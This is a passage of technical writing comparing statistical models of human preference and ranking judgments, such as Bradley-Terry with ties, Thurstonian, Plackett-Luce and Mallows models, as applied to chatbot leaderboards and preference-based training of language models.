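The models so far predict only who wins. Two classic extensions of Bradley-Terry add a tie as a third outcome, with one extra parameter, ν. One is the threshold model of P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper, in which near-equal answers tie. With weights a and b, it gives

P(A wins) = a/(a + νb) and P(B wins) = b/(νa + b),

and a tie takes the remaining probability. The threshold is the natural logarithm of ν, so ν = 1 means no ties. Roger Davidson's model instead treats a tie as a third option with its own weight, ν√(ab):

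P(A wins) = a/(a + b + ν√(ab)) and P(tie) = ν√(ab)/(a + b + ν√(ab)).

In both models, ties become rarer as the gap in quality grows, but at different rates. The table sets ν so that evenly matched systems tie a quarter of the time under each model.

| Weights of A and B | Rao-Kupper: A wins, tie, B wins | Davidson: A wins, tie, B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 37.5%, 25.0%, 37.5% | 37.5%, 25.0%, 37.5% |
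| 4 and 1 | 70.6%, 16.4%, 13.0% | 63.2%, 21.1%, 15.8% |
| 16 and 1 | 90.6%, 5.8%, 3.6% | 81.4%, 13.6%, 5.1% |

Davidson's model keeps the odds of a win for A over a win for B at exactly a to b, the ratio of their weights, so it still follows Luce's rule when ties are allowed. The Rao-Kupper model makes the odds more lopsided than the weights, so weights of 4 and 1 give odds of 5.4 to 1.

A single ν fits chatbot votes badly, but a separate value for each compared pair would greatly overfit them. Ameli and colleagues instead give each system a few tie parameters and combine these with fixed wave-like patterns to compute a threshold for every pair. The patterns depend on the order in which the analyst lists the systems, so the individual parameters are hard to interpret. The error in the next table is averaged over wins, losses and ties, so it is not comparable with the errors of models that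 predict only wins and losses. None of these models has Thurstonian covariances.

| Tie parameters | Total parameters | Rao-Kupper, fitted data | Rao-Kupper, held-out data | Davidson, fitted data | Davidson, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all pairs | 130 | 77.3 | 52.8 | 81.3 | 54.3 |
| 1 per system | 258 | 74.3 | 57.0 | 68.6 | 37.8 |
| 10 per system | 1,419 | 30.9 | 32.7 | 34.7 | 34.2 |
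| 20 per system | 2,709 | 28.8 | 53.0 | 32.1 | 59.1 |

Adding tie parameters always reduces the error on the fitted data. On held-out data, ten per system cut the error by almost 40%, but twenty make it about as large as a single shared parameter does. Ameli and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since 2,709 parameters is not far below the number of compared pairs. The hundredfold reduction in error they report for flexible ties was measured on the fitted data, so the held-out gain is a better guide to what an analyst can expect. Adding correlated noise to the models with ten tie parameters per system reduced the held-out error a little further, from 32.7 to 32.0 for Rao-Kupper and from 34.2 to 31.6 for Davidson.

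The size of the tie parameter also depends on which votes the analyst counts as ties. In the Arena votes that Chen and colleagues used to study voters' rising standards, 18.7% were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad". This choice affects the evidence on correlated noise too. When Bakshi and colleagues used Davidson's model, the multiplier for versions of one model was 1.43 when they counted only plain ties and 1.21 when they also counted "both are bad" votes. The other two multipliers hardly changed.

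Related systems also tie more often. Bakshi and colleagues found that ties of either kind made up 44% of votes between versions of one model, compared with 35% between unrelated systems. When related systems don't tie, the results are more decisive. A Thurstonian model with a tie threshold predicts both effects. Shared noise cancels, so the noisy difference between two answers is more often small enough for a tie, and when it exceeds the threshold, it is more likely to favour the better system. Davidson's model needs separate parameters for the two effects. Bakshi and colleagues leave the threshold version for later work, so nobody has yet shown that a single correlation can account for both.

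### An earlier contest in machine translation

At an annual machine translation workshop, human judges ranked several systems' translations of the same sentence, and the organisers split these rankings into pairs and scored each system by how often it won. In *Models of Translation Competitions* (2013), Mark Hopkins and Jonathan May proposed a model in which the quality of each translation is normally distributed around its system's ability, and two translations tie if the difference in quality is below a threshold. They argued for choosing between such methods by how well each predicts held-out judgments, instead of debating which final ranking looks most sensible.

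Keisuke Sakaguchi, Matt Post and Benjamin Van Durme (2014) then adapted TrueSkill to the same task in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. TrueSkill predicted held-out judgments more accurately than either the win-rate method or Hopkins and May's model. The advantage of Gaussian models over win rates is weak evidence for normal noise, because win rates ignore the strength of a system's opponents. TrueSkill takes that strength into account, but a Bradley-Terry model would have done so just as well.

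## Whether errors become rarer as the gap in quality grows

In both the Plackett-Luce and Thurstonian models, people make fewer errors when one output is much better than another, though the models' curves differ slightly. An error here means a vote for the output with the lower latent score, or the lower place in the central order, whether it comes from carelessness or from unusual taste. In a Mallows model with Kendall distance, the error rate depends only on how many places separate the two outputs in the central order. Mallows-RMJ gives every pair the same error rate, so a weak chatbot is as likely to beat a much stronger one as to beat one that is only slightly stronger.

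### What a plot of win rates would look like

Suppose we plot each pair of systems as a point, with the gap in their latent scores on the horizontal axis and the better system's win rate on the vertical axis. If a score model is right, the points lie along a single curve that starts at 50% and rises towards 100%. If Mallows-RMJ is right, they lie along a horizontal line. Under the Kendall version, the points rise only because systems with a wider gap in scores usually have more systems ranked between them. The table uses the logistic curve for the score model and sets φ to 1/2.

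| Pair of systems | Plackett-Luce | Mallows, Kendall distance | Mallows-RMJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours with a gap of 0.2 | 55.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Neighbours with a gap of 2 | 88.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| A gap of 2, with four systems in between | 88.1% | 93.4% | 66.7% |

When win rates are plotted against gaps in score, some of the agreement is automatic if both come from the same votes, so the analyst should estimate the gaps from other votes. Random clicks keep the curve below 100%, and groups of judges with different preferences can do the same. A curve that rises and then levels off is therefore compatible with a score model. Under Mallows-RMJ, the curve would also be flat for small gaps.

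### Evidence from Chatbot Arena

Arena's voters do not seem to have a fixed error rate. Ameli and colleagues compared the observed win rates among 25 leading systems with the predictions of several models. Even the Rao-Kupper model with a single tie parameter matched the win rates reasonably well. Under Mallows-RMJ, those win rates would take only two values, one for the better system in each pair and one for the worse.

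The Bradley-Terry model had a log loss of 0.6351 on the decisive votes that Ameli and colleagues used. If voters chose the worse system at the same rate e in every pair, no model's expected log loss could be below −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e). The better system would have to win at least 67% of the votes in every pair for that limit to be as low as 0.6351.

If the better system won two votes in three in every pair, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to five such systems would predict that it wins about 57% of votes between neighbours in the ranking and 76% between the best and the worst, because the gaps between scores have to add up. These predictions would typically be off by 7 percentage points. Makur and Singh's test, which adds up the squared errors, would then give a statistic of about 0.10, five times the threshold of 0.019. Yet when they tested small sets of Arena systems, only about 10%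 of random splits exceeded the threshold. The two results come from different samples of votes, but Mallows-RMJ has one error rate for all pairs, so the choice of sample should not matter much.

The Kendall version is harder to rule out. On a long list, the higher-ranked system's win rate rises along an S-shaped curve as the number of places between two systems grows, much as it would in a score model with equally spaced systems. But the prediction for two systems changes when others join the list between them. If φ is 0.906, the model predicts that a system ten places above another wins 67% of the votes. Arena's list grew from 129 systems in the data that Ameli and colleagues used to 427 in November 2026. If the new systems had spread evenly through the list, the two would now be about 33 places apart, and the same φ would predict 91%.

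An analyst could re-estimate φ, but the new estimate would partly reflect how crowded the list is. This objection is based on the model's form rather than a measured misfit, since none of the 30 models Ameli and colleagues fitted was a Mallows model.

The same test is harder to run on single responses. An analyst would need several people's votes on each pair, to see how often they agree, and a measure of the quality gap that does not come from those votes. Training datasets usually have one vote per pair. A reward model's scores are a poor substitute for an independent measure, because the usual training loss is based on the assumption that agreement rises with the gap.

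Tasks with correct answers avoid this problem because the gap can be counted in dots or puzzle moves. But on the two such tasks that Mao and colleagues studied, the normal model outperformed Plackett-Luce as well as Mallows, so its advantage may come more from its separate variances than from how errors depend on the gap.

### Training chatbots with a fixed error rate

Mallows-RMJ has done better for training chatbots. Tang and Feng tested it in Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, a framework that replaces the Bradley-Terry model inside DPO with other models of choice. They took about 64,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and had the chatbot to be trained write five responses to each. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the responses. For pairwise training, Tang and Feng kept only the best and worst of the five. In other versions, the training data recorded which of the five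 was best, or which two were best and in what order.

GPT-4.1-mini then judged the trained chatbots' answers against reference answers. The AlpacaEval 2 benchmark has 805 questions, with reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo, and Arena-Hard has 500 technical prompts, with reference answers from an older GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 also has a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for answer length. The table gives win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and its last column repeats Arena-Hard with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

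| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chatbot | 24.4% | 24.8% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| DPO, best and worst | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 25.9% |
| Mallows-RMJ, best and worst | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
| Plackett-Luce, best of five | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Mallows-RMJ, best of five | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% | 25.4% |
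| Plackett-Luce, top two of five | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% | 24.9% |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 25.8% |

Trained on the same pairs, Mallows-RMJ beat DPO by 8.5 points on AlpacaEval but fell 1.9 points behind once the benchmark adjusted for length. The standard errors are about 1.7 points for the first measure and 0.3 for the second, so chance probably doesn't explain either difference. Training with Mallows-RMJ probably made the chatbot's answers longer, and the judge rated longer answers higher. Length can't explain all of the results, because with the top two responses Mallows-RMJ beat Plackett-Luce on both measures.

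The results also depend on the judge. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, pairwise Mallows-RMJ's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard shrank from 3.9 points to 1.5, and the top-two version's lead disappeared.

Tang and Feng also trained two other chatbots, comparing top-two Mallows-RMJ with DPO on pairs. For Gemma-2-9B-it, Mallows-RMJ scored higher on AlpacaEval (59.8% against 56.1%) but lower after the length adjustment (55.6% against 58.0%). For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it scored much higher on both measures (37.6% against 19.9%, and 29.6% against 23.3%), but the two methods were level on Arena-Hard. Mallows-RMJ also used more information about each prompt than DPO did.

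These experiments provide very little evidence about how people judge, because a reward model made the labels and a language model graded the results. The reward model would rank the same five responses the same way every time, so the labels have none of the variation between votes that an error rate is meant to describe. Pairing the best response with the worst also removes most close calls, where a fixed error rate and a rising curve differ most. Tang and Feng measured the quality of the trained chatbots, not how well each model predicted held-out choices.

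Nor did they train with an exactly fixed error rate. With a logistic curve in place of the step in the exact loss, the loss for a pair becomes

loss = −log φ(x) × σ(reward of the rejected response − reward of the chosen response).

The smoothed version is no longer the negative log-likelihood of a model of choices, because the implied probabilities of the two possible votes do not add up to a constant. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives a win rate that starts at 50% for equal rewards and levels off at 1/(1 + φ) as the gap in reward grows. With φ at 1/2, the win rate is 58% for a gap of 1, 63% for a gap of 2 and 66% for a gap of 4. The smoothed version is therefore closer to a score model with a ceiling on the win rate than to Mallows-RMJ.

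### Other reasons for the gain

The ceiling may be what helps, and Tang and Feng's analysis of the gradients shows how it could protect training from noisy labels. DPO weights each comparison by σ(reward of the rejected response − reward of the chosen response). The weight is 0.98 when the chatbot's implied reward for the chosen response is 4 lower than for the rejected one, 0.50 when the rewards are equal, and 0.02 when the chosen response's reward is 4 higher. For the smoothed Mallows-RMJ loss, the corresponding weights are 0.02, 0.25 and 0.02, before multiplying by −log φ(x).

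DPO therefore gives the most weight to comparisons that the chatbot gets most badly wrong according to the labels, while Mallows-RMJ gives these almost no weight and concentrates on close calls. If many of those labels are mistaken, giving them little weight helps. This benefit comes from the bounded loss and would exist even if people made fewer errors as the gap in quality grew. An experiment could test this explanation by giving DPO a similar bound or by flipping a known share of the labels.

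Tang and Feng also weight prompts by the entropy of the chatbot's predictions, as MallowsPO does, so some of the gain may come from this weighting.

The number of responses and how much of their order is kept also matter. Tang and Feng varied both for Mallows-RMJ on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

| Responses per prompt | Part of the order kept | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
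|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Best | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| 3 | Best | 50.5% | 40.3% | 36.3% |
| 3 | Top two | 49.7% | 39.6% | 36.9% |
| 5 | Best | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| 5 | Top two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |
| 5 | Top three | 52.6% | 41.1% | 37.7% |
| 5 | Top four, which fixes the whole order | 51.1% | 39.9% | 37.4% |

Going from two responses to five improved results on AlpacaEval but increased the training time from 1.5 hours to 3.5. Keeping more of the order took no extra time, but going beyond the top two brought no clear benefit. Tang and Feng suggest that lower-ranked responses are harder to tell apart, so ordering them adds noise. The differences in results are small, so this explanation is uncertain. If it is right, some pairs have higher error rates than others, which contradicts Mallows-RMJ.

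Training on each ranking directly, rather than splitting it into pairs, improved the chatbot more than switching from Plackett-Luce to Mallows-RMJ did. When Tang and Feng split each top-two ranking into the seven pairs it implies and trained DPO on them, the chatbot's win rate on AlpacaEval was 38.5% after 11.5 hours of training. The Plackett-Luce loss on the same rankings gave 47.7% in 3.5 hours, a gain of about nine points. Switching to Mallows-RMJ added about five more. The top-two version of Mallows-RMJ also matched DPO's full-data performance with about 40% of the data.

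### Human rankings outside AI

In direct comparisons on people's rankings of things other than AI outputs, Plackett-Luce tends to do better than Mallows models when there are many rankings. *Choosing to Rank* found that Plackett-Luce predicted held-out sushi rankings and ballots from three Irish elections markedly better than a Mallows model with Kendall distance. Some of the difference may come from the fitting, because the comparison used a quick approximate method to find the Mallows model's central order.

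Plackett-Luce probably does better mainly because it is more flexible. For ten kinds of sushi, it has nine free gaps between scores, while a Mallows model uses one φ for every gap. Thousands of rankings are more than enough to estimate nine numbers. Seshadri and colleagues later found that a still more flexible model predicted held-out rankings better than either on elections, sushi, car races and search results. It predicted people's first choices about as well as Plackett-Luce did, and their later choices better.

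Feng and Tang's results were more favourable to Mallows-RMJ when they predicted single choices instead of whole rankings. They used 4,000 people's rankings of sushi for fitting and another 1,000 for testing, and inferred from each ranking which item the person would choose from a given menu. Mallows-RMJ predicted especially well when the fitting data covered only a few different menus. This makes sense because a model with one order and one error rate is less able to fit the peculiarities of the menus it has seen. The comparison may have been unfair to the Kendall version, since the best earlier method for fitting it to choices can miss the true central order even with ample data.

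A Mallows model did clearly better on a much smaller dataset in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (Jiang and Nicholls, 2024). The data come from twelfth-century English royal documents, which list their witnesses in order of social importance. Jiang and Nicholls used the order of the bishops. They fitted mixtures, which allow for several groups of lists with different orders, and estimated how well each mixture would predict new lists. The Mallows mixture scored −72.9 and the other mixture scored −173.2, where higher is better.

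| Period | Lists | Bishops | Mallows mixture | Plackett-Luce mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1131–1133 | 21 | 15 | −72.9 | −173.2 |
| 1100–1103 | 13 | 9 | −33.9 | −77.5 |

The standard errors are between 10 and 18, so both differences are large. For the later period, the best Mallows mixture had one group, while the best Plackett-Luce mixture had four. With 21 short lists, it is hard to estimate a separate weight for each of 15 bishops, let alone in four groups. The lists also followed a strict hierarchy with few mistakes. A Mallows model can represent this with a small φ, whereas Plackett-Luce needs a very large ratio between each bishop's weight and the next. Models that left some bishops unordered scored better than both, at −48.2 and −23.3.

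The choice of criterion can also change which model scores better. Welden's (2019) bachelor's thesis, *Performance Measures for Assessing the Realism of Ordinal Preference Models*, found that Plackett-Luce generally fitted better but that the Mallows model did better on one information criterion. It isn't obvious how such a criterion should count the Mallows model's central order. If the analyst counts only φ, the criterion doesn't penalize choosing the central order from the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten items.

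Error rates can also vary within a single ballot. Pearce, Lipman and colleagues (2026), in *Can Statistical Models Capture Mamdani’s Success?*, analysed 1,071,081 ballots from New York City's 2025 Democratic primary for mayor, where voters could rank up to five of eleven candidates. They did not fit a Mallows model, but argue that it is unrealistic for elections because it makes all rankings at the same distance from the central order equally likely. Voters usually have firm views about the leading candidates but may order the obscure ones almost at random.

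Pearce and colleagues compared Plackett-Luce with the Benter model, which raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1 that can vary by ballot position. Suppose two candidates have weights of 4 and 1. If the power is 1, the stronger one is chosen over the other 80% of the time. If the power is 0.5 further down the ballot, the odds drop to 2 to 1 and the share to 67%, so the same gap in quality can produce more errors near the bottom of a ranking than at the top. The Benter model fit better than Plackett-Luce by the Bayesian information criterion with any number of voter groups from one to six.

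The sushi and election results are most relevant to leaderboards, where many votes cover a fixed set of systems, some close in quality and others far apart. That is enough data to estimate each gap, so there is little reason to accept a Mallows model's single error rate. The bishops case is more like a small panel ranking answers to a question with a clear standard, where agreement is high and data are scarce. The Benter result matters when labellers rank many responses at once, as they did for InstructGPT, but not for pairwise votes, which have no lower positions for labellers to fill carelessly.

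## Whether a ranking of several outputs depends on what else is in the list

Plackett-Luce assumes that a third output does not change how people choose between the other two, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pairwise votes cannot show whether this is true, because the voter never sees a third output. Enough votes can show that the Bradley-Terry model fits the pairs poorly, but even if it fits every pair perfectly, people may still depart from Plackett-Luce when they rank three outputs at once.

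### What a ranking of three adds

In the running example, Plackett-Luce, Case V and the Mallows model with Kendall distance differ by less than five percentage points on the probability that A is preferred to C. They differ much more on this probability among rankings of all three responses that put B first, which make up about 29% of rankings under each model.

| Model | Odds of A to C as first choice | Odds of A over C once B has come first | Share of B-first rankings with C above A |
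|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | 4.0 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 | 20% |
| Thurstonian, Case V | 4.9 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 | 26% |
| Mallows, Kendall distance | 4.0 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 | 33% |

Under Case V, when B comes first, it is often because A looked unusually poor to that judge, so A's advantage over C is smaller in those rankings. With Gumbel noise, knowing which response came first gives no information about the order of the rest.

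An analyst who knows the scores in advance and accepts the same risks of error as in the earlier calculation for pairwise votes needs about 1,400 rankings to reject Plackett-Luce if Case V is true, and about 270 if the Mallows model is true. Using only votes on A against C, the analyst would need 41,000 votes to reject Plackett-Luce if Case V is true.

In a Thurstonian model, the first-choice odds depend on which outputs are present even though each output's noisy score does not, so changing odds do not prove that judges react to the list. Marden lets the reader decide whether this counts against Luce's axiom or against Thurstone. A more direct check for interaction compares how often A finishes above C in a ranking with how often A beats C when people see only those two. Plackett-Luce and Thurstonian models both predict that the two rates will be equal. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models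 for Ranking* (2026) points out that under Plackett-Luce, the analyst does not need to know whether a judge ranked only the listed items or a longer list that someone later shortened.

### Near-duplicates

Suppose A and B are equally good, and the list also contains A′, a copy of A with one word changed. Plackett-Luce gives all three the same weight, so each has a one-third chance of coming first. Adding the copy cuts B's chance from one half to one third. This seems wrong, since people who preferred B to A should also prefer B to A′.

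A Thurstonian model can avoid this by letting the noise on A and A′ correlate. If all three responses have the same mean and variance, and B's noise is independent, then

P(B comes first) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2)/(2π),

where ρ is the correlation between A and A′.

| Correlation between A and A′ | B comes first | B comes second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 10% |
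| 1 | 50% | 0% |

Every pair splits 50–50 in every row, so the rows can't be told apart from pairwise votes, however many are collected. Bakshi and colleagues' estimates imply a correlation of 0.47 between two versions of one chatbot, which would give B about a 38% chance of being ranked first. In a Mallows model, the three responses can be equal only if φ is 1, when all rankings are equally likely and B's chance is again one third.

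Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that preferences between texts cannot satisfy the independence assumption, because any text has others that mean practically the same. In their example, "dog", "cat" and "feline" are three guesses at a person's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs, adding "feline" should split the cat lovers' choices between "cat" and "feline" and leave "dog" with half of all choices.

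They also showed that the assumption can reverse a reward model's preferences. For the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", they collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the judges, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one otherwise. The judges chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether they saw one answer from each system or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. A reward model trained on the choices between two answers predicted about 70% of new choices correctly. A reward model trained on the choices among four did worse than a coin flip, because it scored the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

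In the lists of four, three similar answers share 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. Plackett-Luce therefore gives the GPT-3.5 answer the largest weight. With three copies of the popular answer and one rival, the rival gets the largest weight whenever fewer than three-quarters of judges prefer the popular answer.

The next table shows how much the form of the judgment matters. It assumes that 70% of judges like all the GPT-4 answers equally and prefer them to the GPT-3.5 answer, that the other 30% have the opposite preference, and that there is no other noise.

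| Judgments used to fit Plackett-Luce | Fitted chance that a GPT-4 answer beats the GPT-3.5 answer |
|---|---|
| Pairwise votes | 70% |
| Best of four | 44% |
| Full ranking of four | 80% |
| Full ranking of four, split into pairs | 70% |

When a ranking depends on what else is in the list, splitting it into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, has an advantage that may outweigh the loss of precision. This dependence is more likely to affect data in which users pick one image out of four, because several images from one prompt may look alike.

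The problem can carry over to the trained chatbot. Xu and colleagues analysed a case in which the chatbot writes the responses that people judge, the responses fall into two kinds, and each judge likes only one kind. If 80% of the chatbot's responses are of the popular kind and judges choose the best of four, training with unlimited data makes the chatbot produce only the unpopular kind unless at least 66% of judges prefer the popular one. When judges compare pairs, the threshold is 50%, as it should be. The more often the chatbot already writes the popular kind, the more those responses split the votes of the judges who like them.

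*VALUEFLOW* (2026) uses Plackett-Luce to score how strongly texts express particular values, and argues that the model smooths such inconsistencies into the single set of scores that best explains all the comparisons. This is reasonable when context effects are small and point in different directions. But near-duplicates shift the scores in the same direction every time, so collecting more lists of the same kind makes the analyst more confident in the wrong order.

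Voting theorists use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" to mean a different property, that adding a third option should not change which of two options a method favours. In a simulation with synthetic preferences, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found that standard training violated this property. The trained model almost always produced the majority's choice when there were two options, but switched to the other one when a third was added to the data. This can happen even if each judge's own choices follow Luce's axiom.

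### Three assumptions to test

Using Plackett-Luce for rankings involves three assumptions that an experiment could test separately.

| Assumption | Test |
|---|---|
| The odds between two outputs do not depend on the rest of the list | Show the same two outputs alongside different companions |
| Judges take equal care at the top and bottom of the list | Estimate the weights from first choices and from later choices, then compare them |
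| It does not matter whether judges pick the best or the worst first | Ask a random half of the judges to start with the worst |

The last assumption conflicts with Plackett-Luce itself unless all weights are equal, although the conflict is usually too small to notice.

Research on consumer choice has reported several violations of the assumption that the relative odds of choosing two options don't depend on what else is available. People often choose a product less when a similar one is also available. They tend to choose a product more often when a more extreme alternative makes it look like a compromise, or when a slightly worse version of it is added as a decoy. If a decoy makes people choose the original more often, it also contradicts every Thurstonian model, because in those models an extra competitor cannot raise an item's chance of having the highest noisy score. In the same way,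 a clumsy rewrite of answer A might make A look better.

Seshadri and Ugander (2020) caution in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that most such demonstrations compare one pair with one set of three. The reported effects also often conflict in direction and size, so they are a poor guide to longer lists.

### How much data a general test needs

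Luce estimated that it would take thousands of choices to test whether the odds between two items stay the same when a third is added. Economists developed formal tests of this independence from 1977 onwards, but in later simulations the tests often rejected independence when it was true, even with very large samples, and often missed real violations.

Part of the difficulty of testing independence is unavoidable, because independence can fail in any list and a failure in one list need not appear in any other. With four outputs there are 11 possible lists of two or more, but with 20 there are over a million. Seshadri and Ugander prove that the number of choices a test needs in the worst case grows at least as fast as the square root of the total length of all the lists it covers, apart from factors that depend on how the lists overlap. If the test covers every possible list drawn from n outputs,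 this is roughly 2^(n/2), so adding two outputs about doubles the number of choices needed. Detecting a violation half as large takes four times as many choices.

This limit applies to tests that must catch any violation. If an analyst cares only about pairs, the amount of data required grows in proportion to n, and Makur and Singh's test achieves that rate. A test aimed at near-duplicates or at lists of three can also need little data. Even a general test covers only 11 lists when a panel always ranks the same four chatbots, but it is infeasible for a leaderboard of hundreds of systems.

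### A model in which the list matters

Seshadri and colleagues' flexible model, which outperformed Plackett-Luce, is called contextual repeated selection. Like Plackett-Luce, it builds a ranking from the top down, but each item's appeal depends on which others remain. The number u(x, z) measures how much the presence of z raises or lowers the appeal of x. The weight of x, which is used to find the chance that a judge picks it, is e^(total), where the total is the sum of u(x, z) over the other remaining items.

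The model handles near-duplicates easily. Suppose A and A′ each lower the other's appeal by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, and every other effect among A, A′ and a third output B is zero. Each pair still splits evenly. When all three are present, A and A′ each have weight 1/2 and B has weight 1, so B comes first half the time. If each item has the same effect on all the others, the model reduces to Plackett-Luce.

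Ten items have 90 such effects, compared with nine free gaps between Plackett-Luce scores, and the number of effects grows with the square of the list's length. For long lists, Seshadri and colleagues give each item two short vectors and compute each effect from the vectors of the two items involved. The table shows the average log loss per held-out ranking with vectors of length eight.

| Rankings | Plackett-Luce | Contextual repeated selection | Mallows, as fitted |
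|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of sushi | 14.24 | 13.47 | 22.23 |
| Election, Dublin North | 8.36 | 7.59 | 11.65 |
| Election, Dublin West | 6.36 | 5.86 | 7.21 |
| Election, Meath | 8.46 | 7.56 | 11.85 |
| NASCAR races | 113.0 | 102.6 | 238.5 |
| Search engine results | 12.2 | 9.8 | 22.5 |

A model that treats all orders of ten kinds of sushi as equally likely has a loss of 15.10. Plackett-Luce lowers the loss by 0.86, and the contextual model lowers it by 1.63, nearly twice as much. On another collection of datasets, the contextual model did no better than Plackett-Luce.

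The Mallows figures deserve little weight. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their Mallows fits did worse than uniform guessing, which scores 15.10 on the sushi data. A Mallows model with φ set to 1 matches uniform guessing, so a properly fitted one should not do much worse than that. The fitting must be at fault, and the comparison therefore does not measure how far the Mallows family trails the others.

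Seshadri and colleagues suggest that the contextual model's gains just below the top of the ballot arise because many voters rank one party's candidates and then stop, so a first choice from one party makes a second choice from the same party more likely. This would violate independence in the pooled data, but individual voters need not be reacting to the list. A mixture of loyal supporters of different parties would produce the same pattern, as cat lovers and dog lovers do in the pet example.

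### Rankings with a known true order

Differences in taste matter less when a task has a correct answer. In the puzzle and dot tasks that Mao and colleagues analysed, people ranked four pictures at a time. The puzzles in a set might be 7, 10, 13 and 16 moves from the solution, and the dot pictures had around 200 dots each. Each task had four levels of difficulty, with 40 sets of pictures per level and about 20 people ranking each set, or about 3,200 rankings per task.

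Mao and colleagues found that the normal model fit better, but they checked this on the same rankings they used to fit it, and they compared shares for pairs rather than whole rankings. Their result supports unequal noise, but it does not show whether the odds between two pictures depend on the other pictures in the list.

The errors give some evidence about whether people take equal care throughout a list. With puzzles, people ordered neighbours less accurately further down the list. However, the lower puzzles were also further from the solution and so harder to judge, which alone could explain the decline. With dots, neighbours differed by a similar percentage throughout, and at the easier levels accuracy did not fall noticeably down the list, so people seem able to rank four items with fairly even care. At the hardest level, where neighbours differed by only three dots, people were more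 certain about the pictures with the fewest and the most dots than about those in between, a pattern that a Mallows model with a single φ cannot reproduce.

### Human rankings of chatbots

The best recent data on AI outputs come from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 530 people from 52 countries talked with four anonymous chatbots side by side and then ranked them, once for each of four topics. One chatbot was an unmodified Llama model. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned two other versions of it on human preferences, one on everyone's preferences pooled and the other with an adjustment for each user. The fourth chatbot received a description of the user in its prompt.

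Kirk and colleagues fitted Plackett-Luce to the rankings and found that people would prefer the pooled version to the unmodified chatbot 58% of the time, the personalised version 59% and the prompted version 43%. They also fitted a rank-ordered logit, which is Plackett-Luce with adjustments for technical errors during the conversations, and a similar model that used only each person's first choice. All three led to the same conclusions about which chatbots people liked. They did not report a test of how well Plackett-Luce fit.

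Their estimates still allow a rough test. If Plackett-Luce holds, first choices and full rankings should give the same odds, apart from sampling error. The table shows each chatbot's odds against the unmodified one.

| Chatbot | Full rankings, which is also what Plackett-Luce predicts for first choices | Case V prediction for first choices | First choices, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, pooled | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
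| Fine-tuned, personalised | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.70 |
| Prompted | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

For both fine-tuned chatbots, the full-ranking odds and the first-choice odds differ by about 2.7 standard errors if we treat the two estimates as independent. Both estimates come from the same rankings, so the true uncertainty in the difference is probably smaller. Rankings of how personalised each chatbot felt show the same pattern. This is fairly good evidence against Plackett-Luce for these data.

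The normal noise in Case V explains more of the pattern than carelessness near the bottom of the list does. Carelessness would pull all the full-ranking odds towards even, but the prompted chatbot's odds are no closer to even in the full rankings than in the first choices. For four items of similar quality, Case V predicts that the logarithm of the first-choice odds will be about 1.29 times the value from a Plackett-Luce fit to full rankings, which gives the middle column. All three observed odds are still 10% to 14% higher than predicted, which suggests that the unmodified chatbot came first less often than Case V predicts. It may have divided people less than the others did, so that few people ranked it first or last. A Thurstonian model with unequal variances could test this idea, but nobody seems to have fitted one to these rankings.

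PRISM-X also provides direct evidence that people judge an output partly by the other outputs shown with it. When another chatbot's first reply failed because of a technical error, people rated each of the working chatbots 1.7 points higher on a 100-point scale. This effect is small compared with the 56 points that the failed chatbot lost. It is compatible with independence, because raising all the working chatbots equally leaves the odds between them unchanged.

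Much of the noise comes from inconsistency in each person's own judgments. Kirk and colleagues turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person had just given. The favourite matched only 68.8% of the time, and the average rank correlation was 0.57, which means that about one pair in five changed order.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared Plackett-Luce, Thurstonian and Mallows models on human rankings of AI outputs. Mao and colleagues compared all three on rankings of sushi, puzzles and dots, but did not test them on held-out rankings.

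An experiment to test whether rankings depend on the rest of the list would use prompts with four responses each: A, a lightly reworded copy of A, a different response B that ties with A in pairwise votes, and a weaker response C. Different people would see pairs, lists of three with and without the copy, or all four, and a random half would rank from worst to best. The analyst would fit each model to some people's rankings and measure how well it predicts other people's. Having some people repeat their rankings on another day would help separate the effect of the list from differences in taste.

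The near-duplicate part would need about 135 rankings of A, its copy and B to have an 80% chance of rejecting Plackett-Luce if the noise on A and the copy has a correlation of 0.9. With a correlation of 0.47, it would need about 770.

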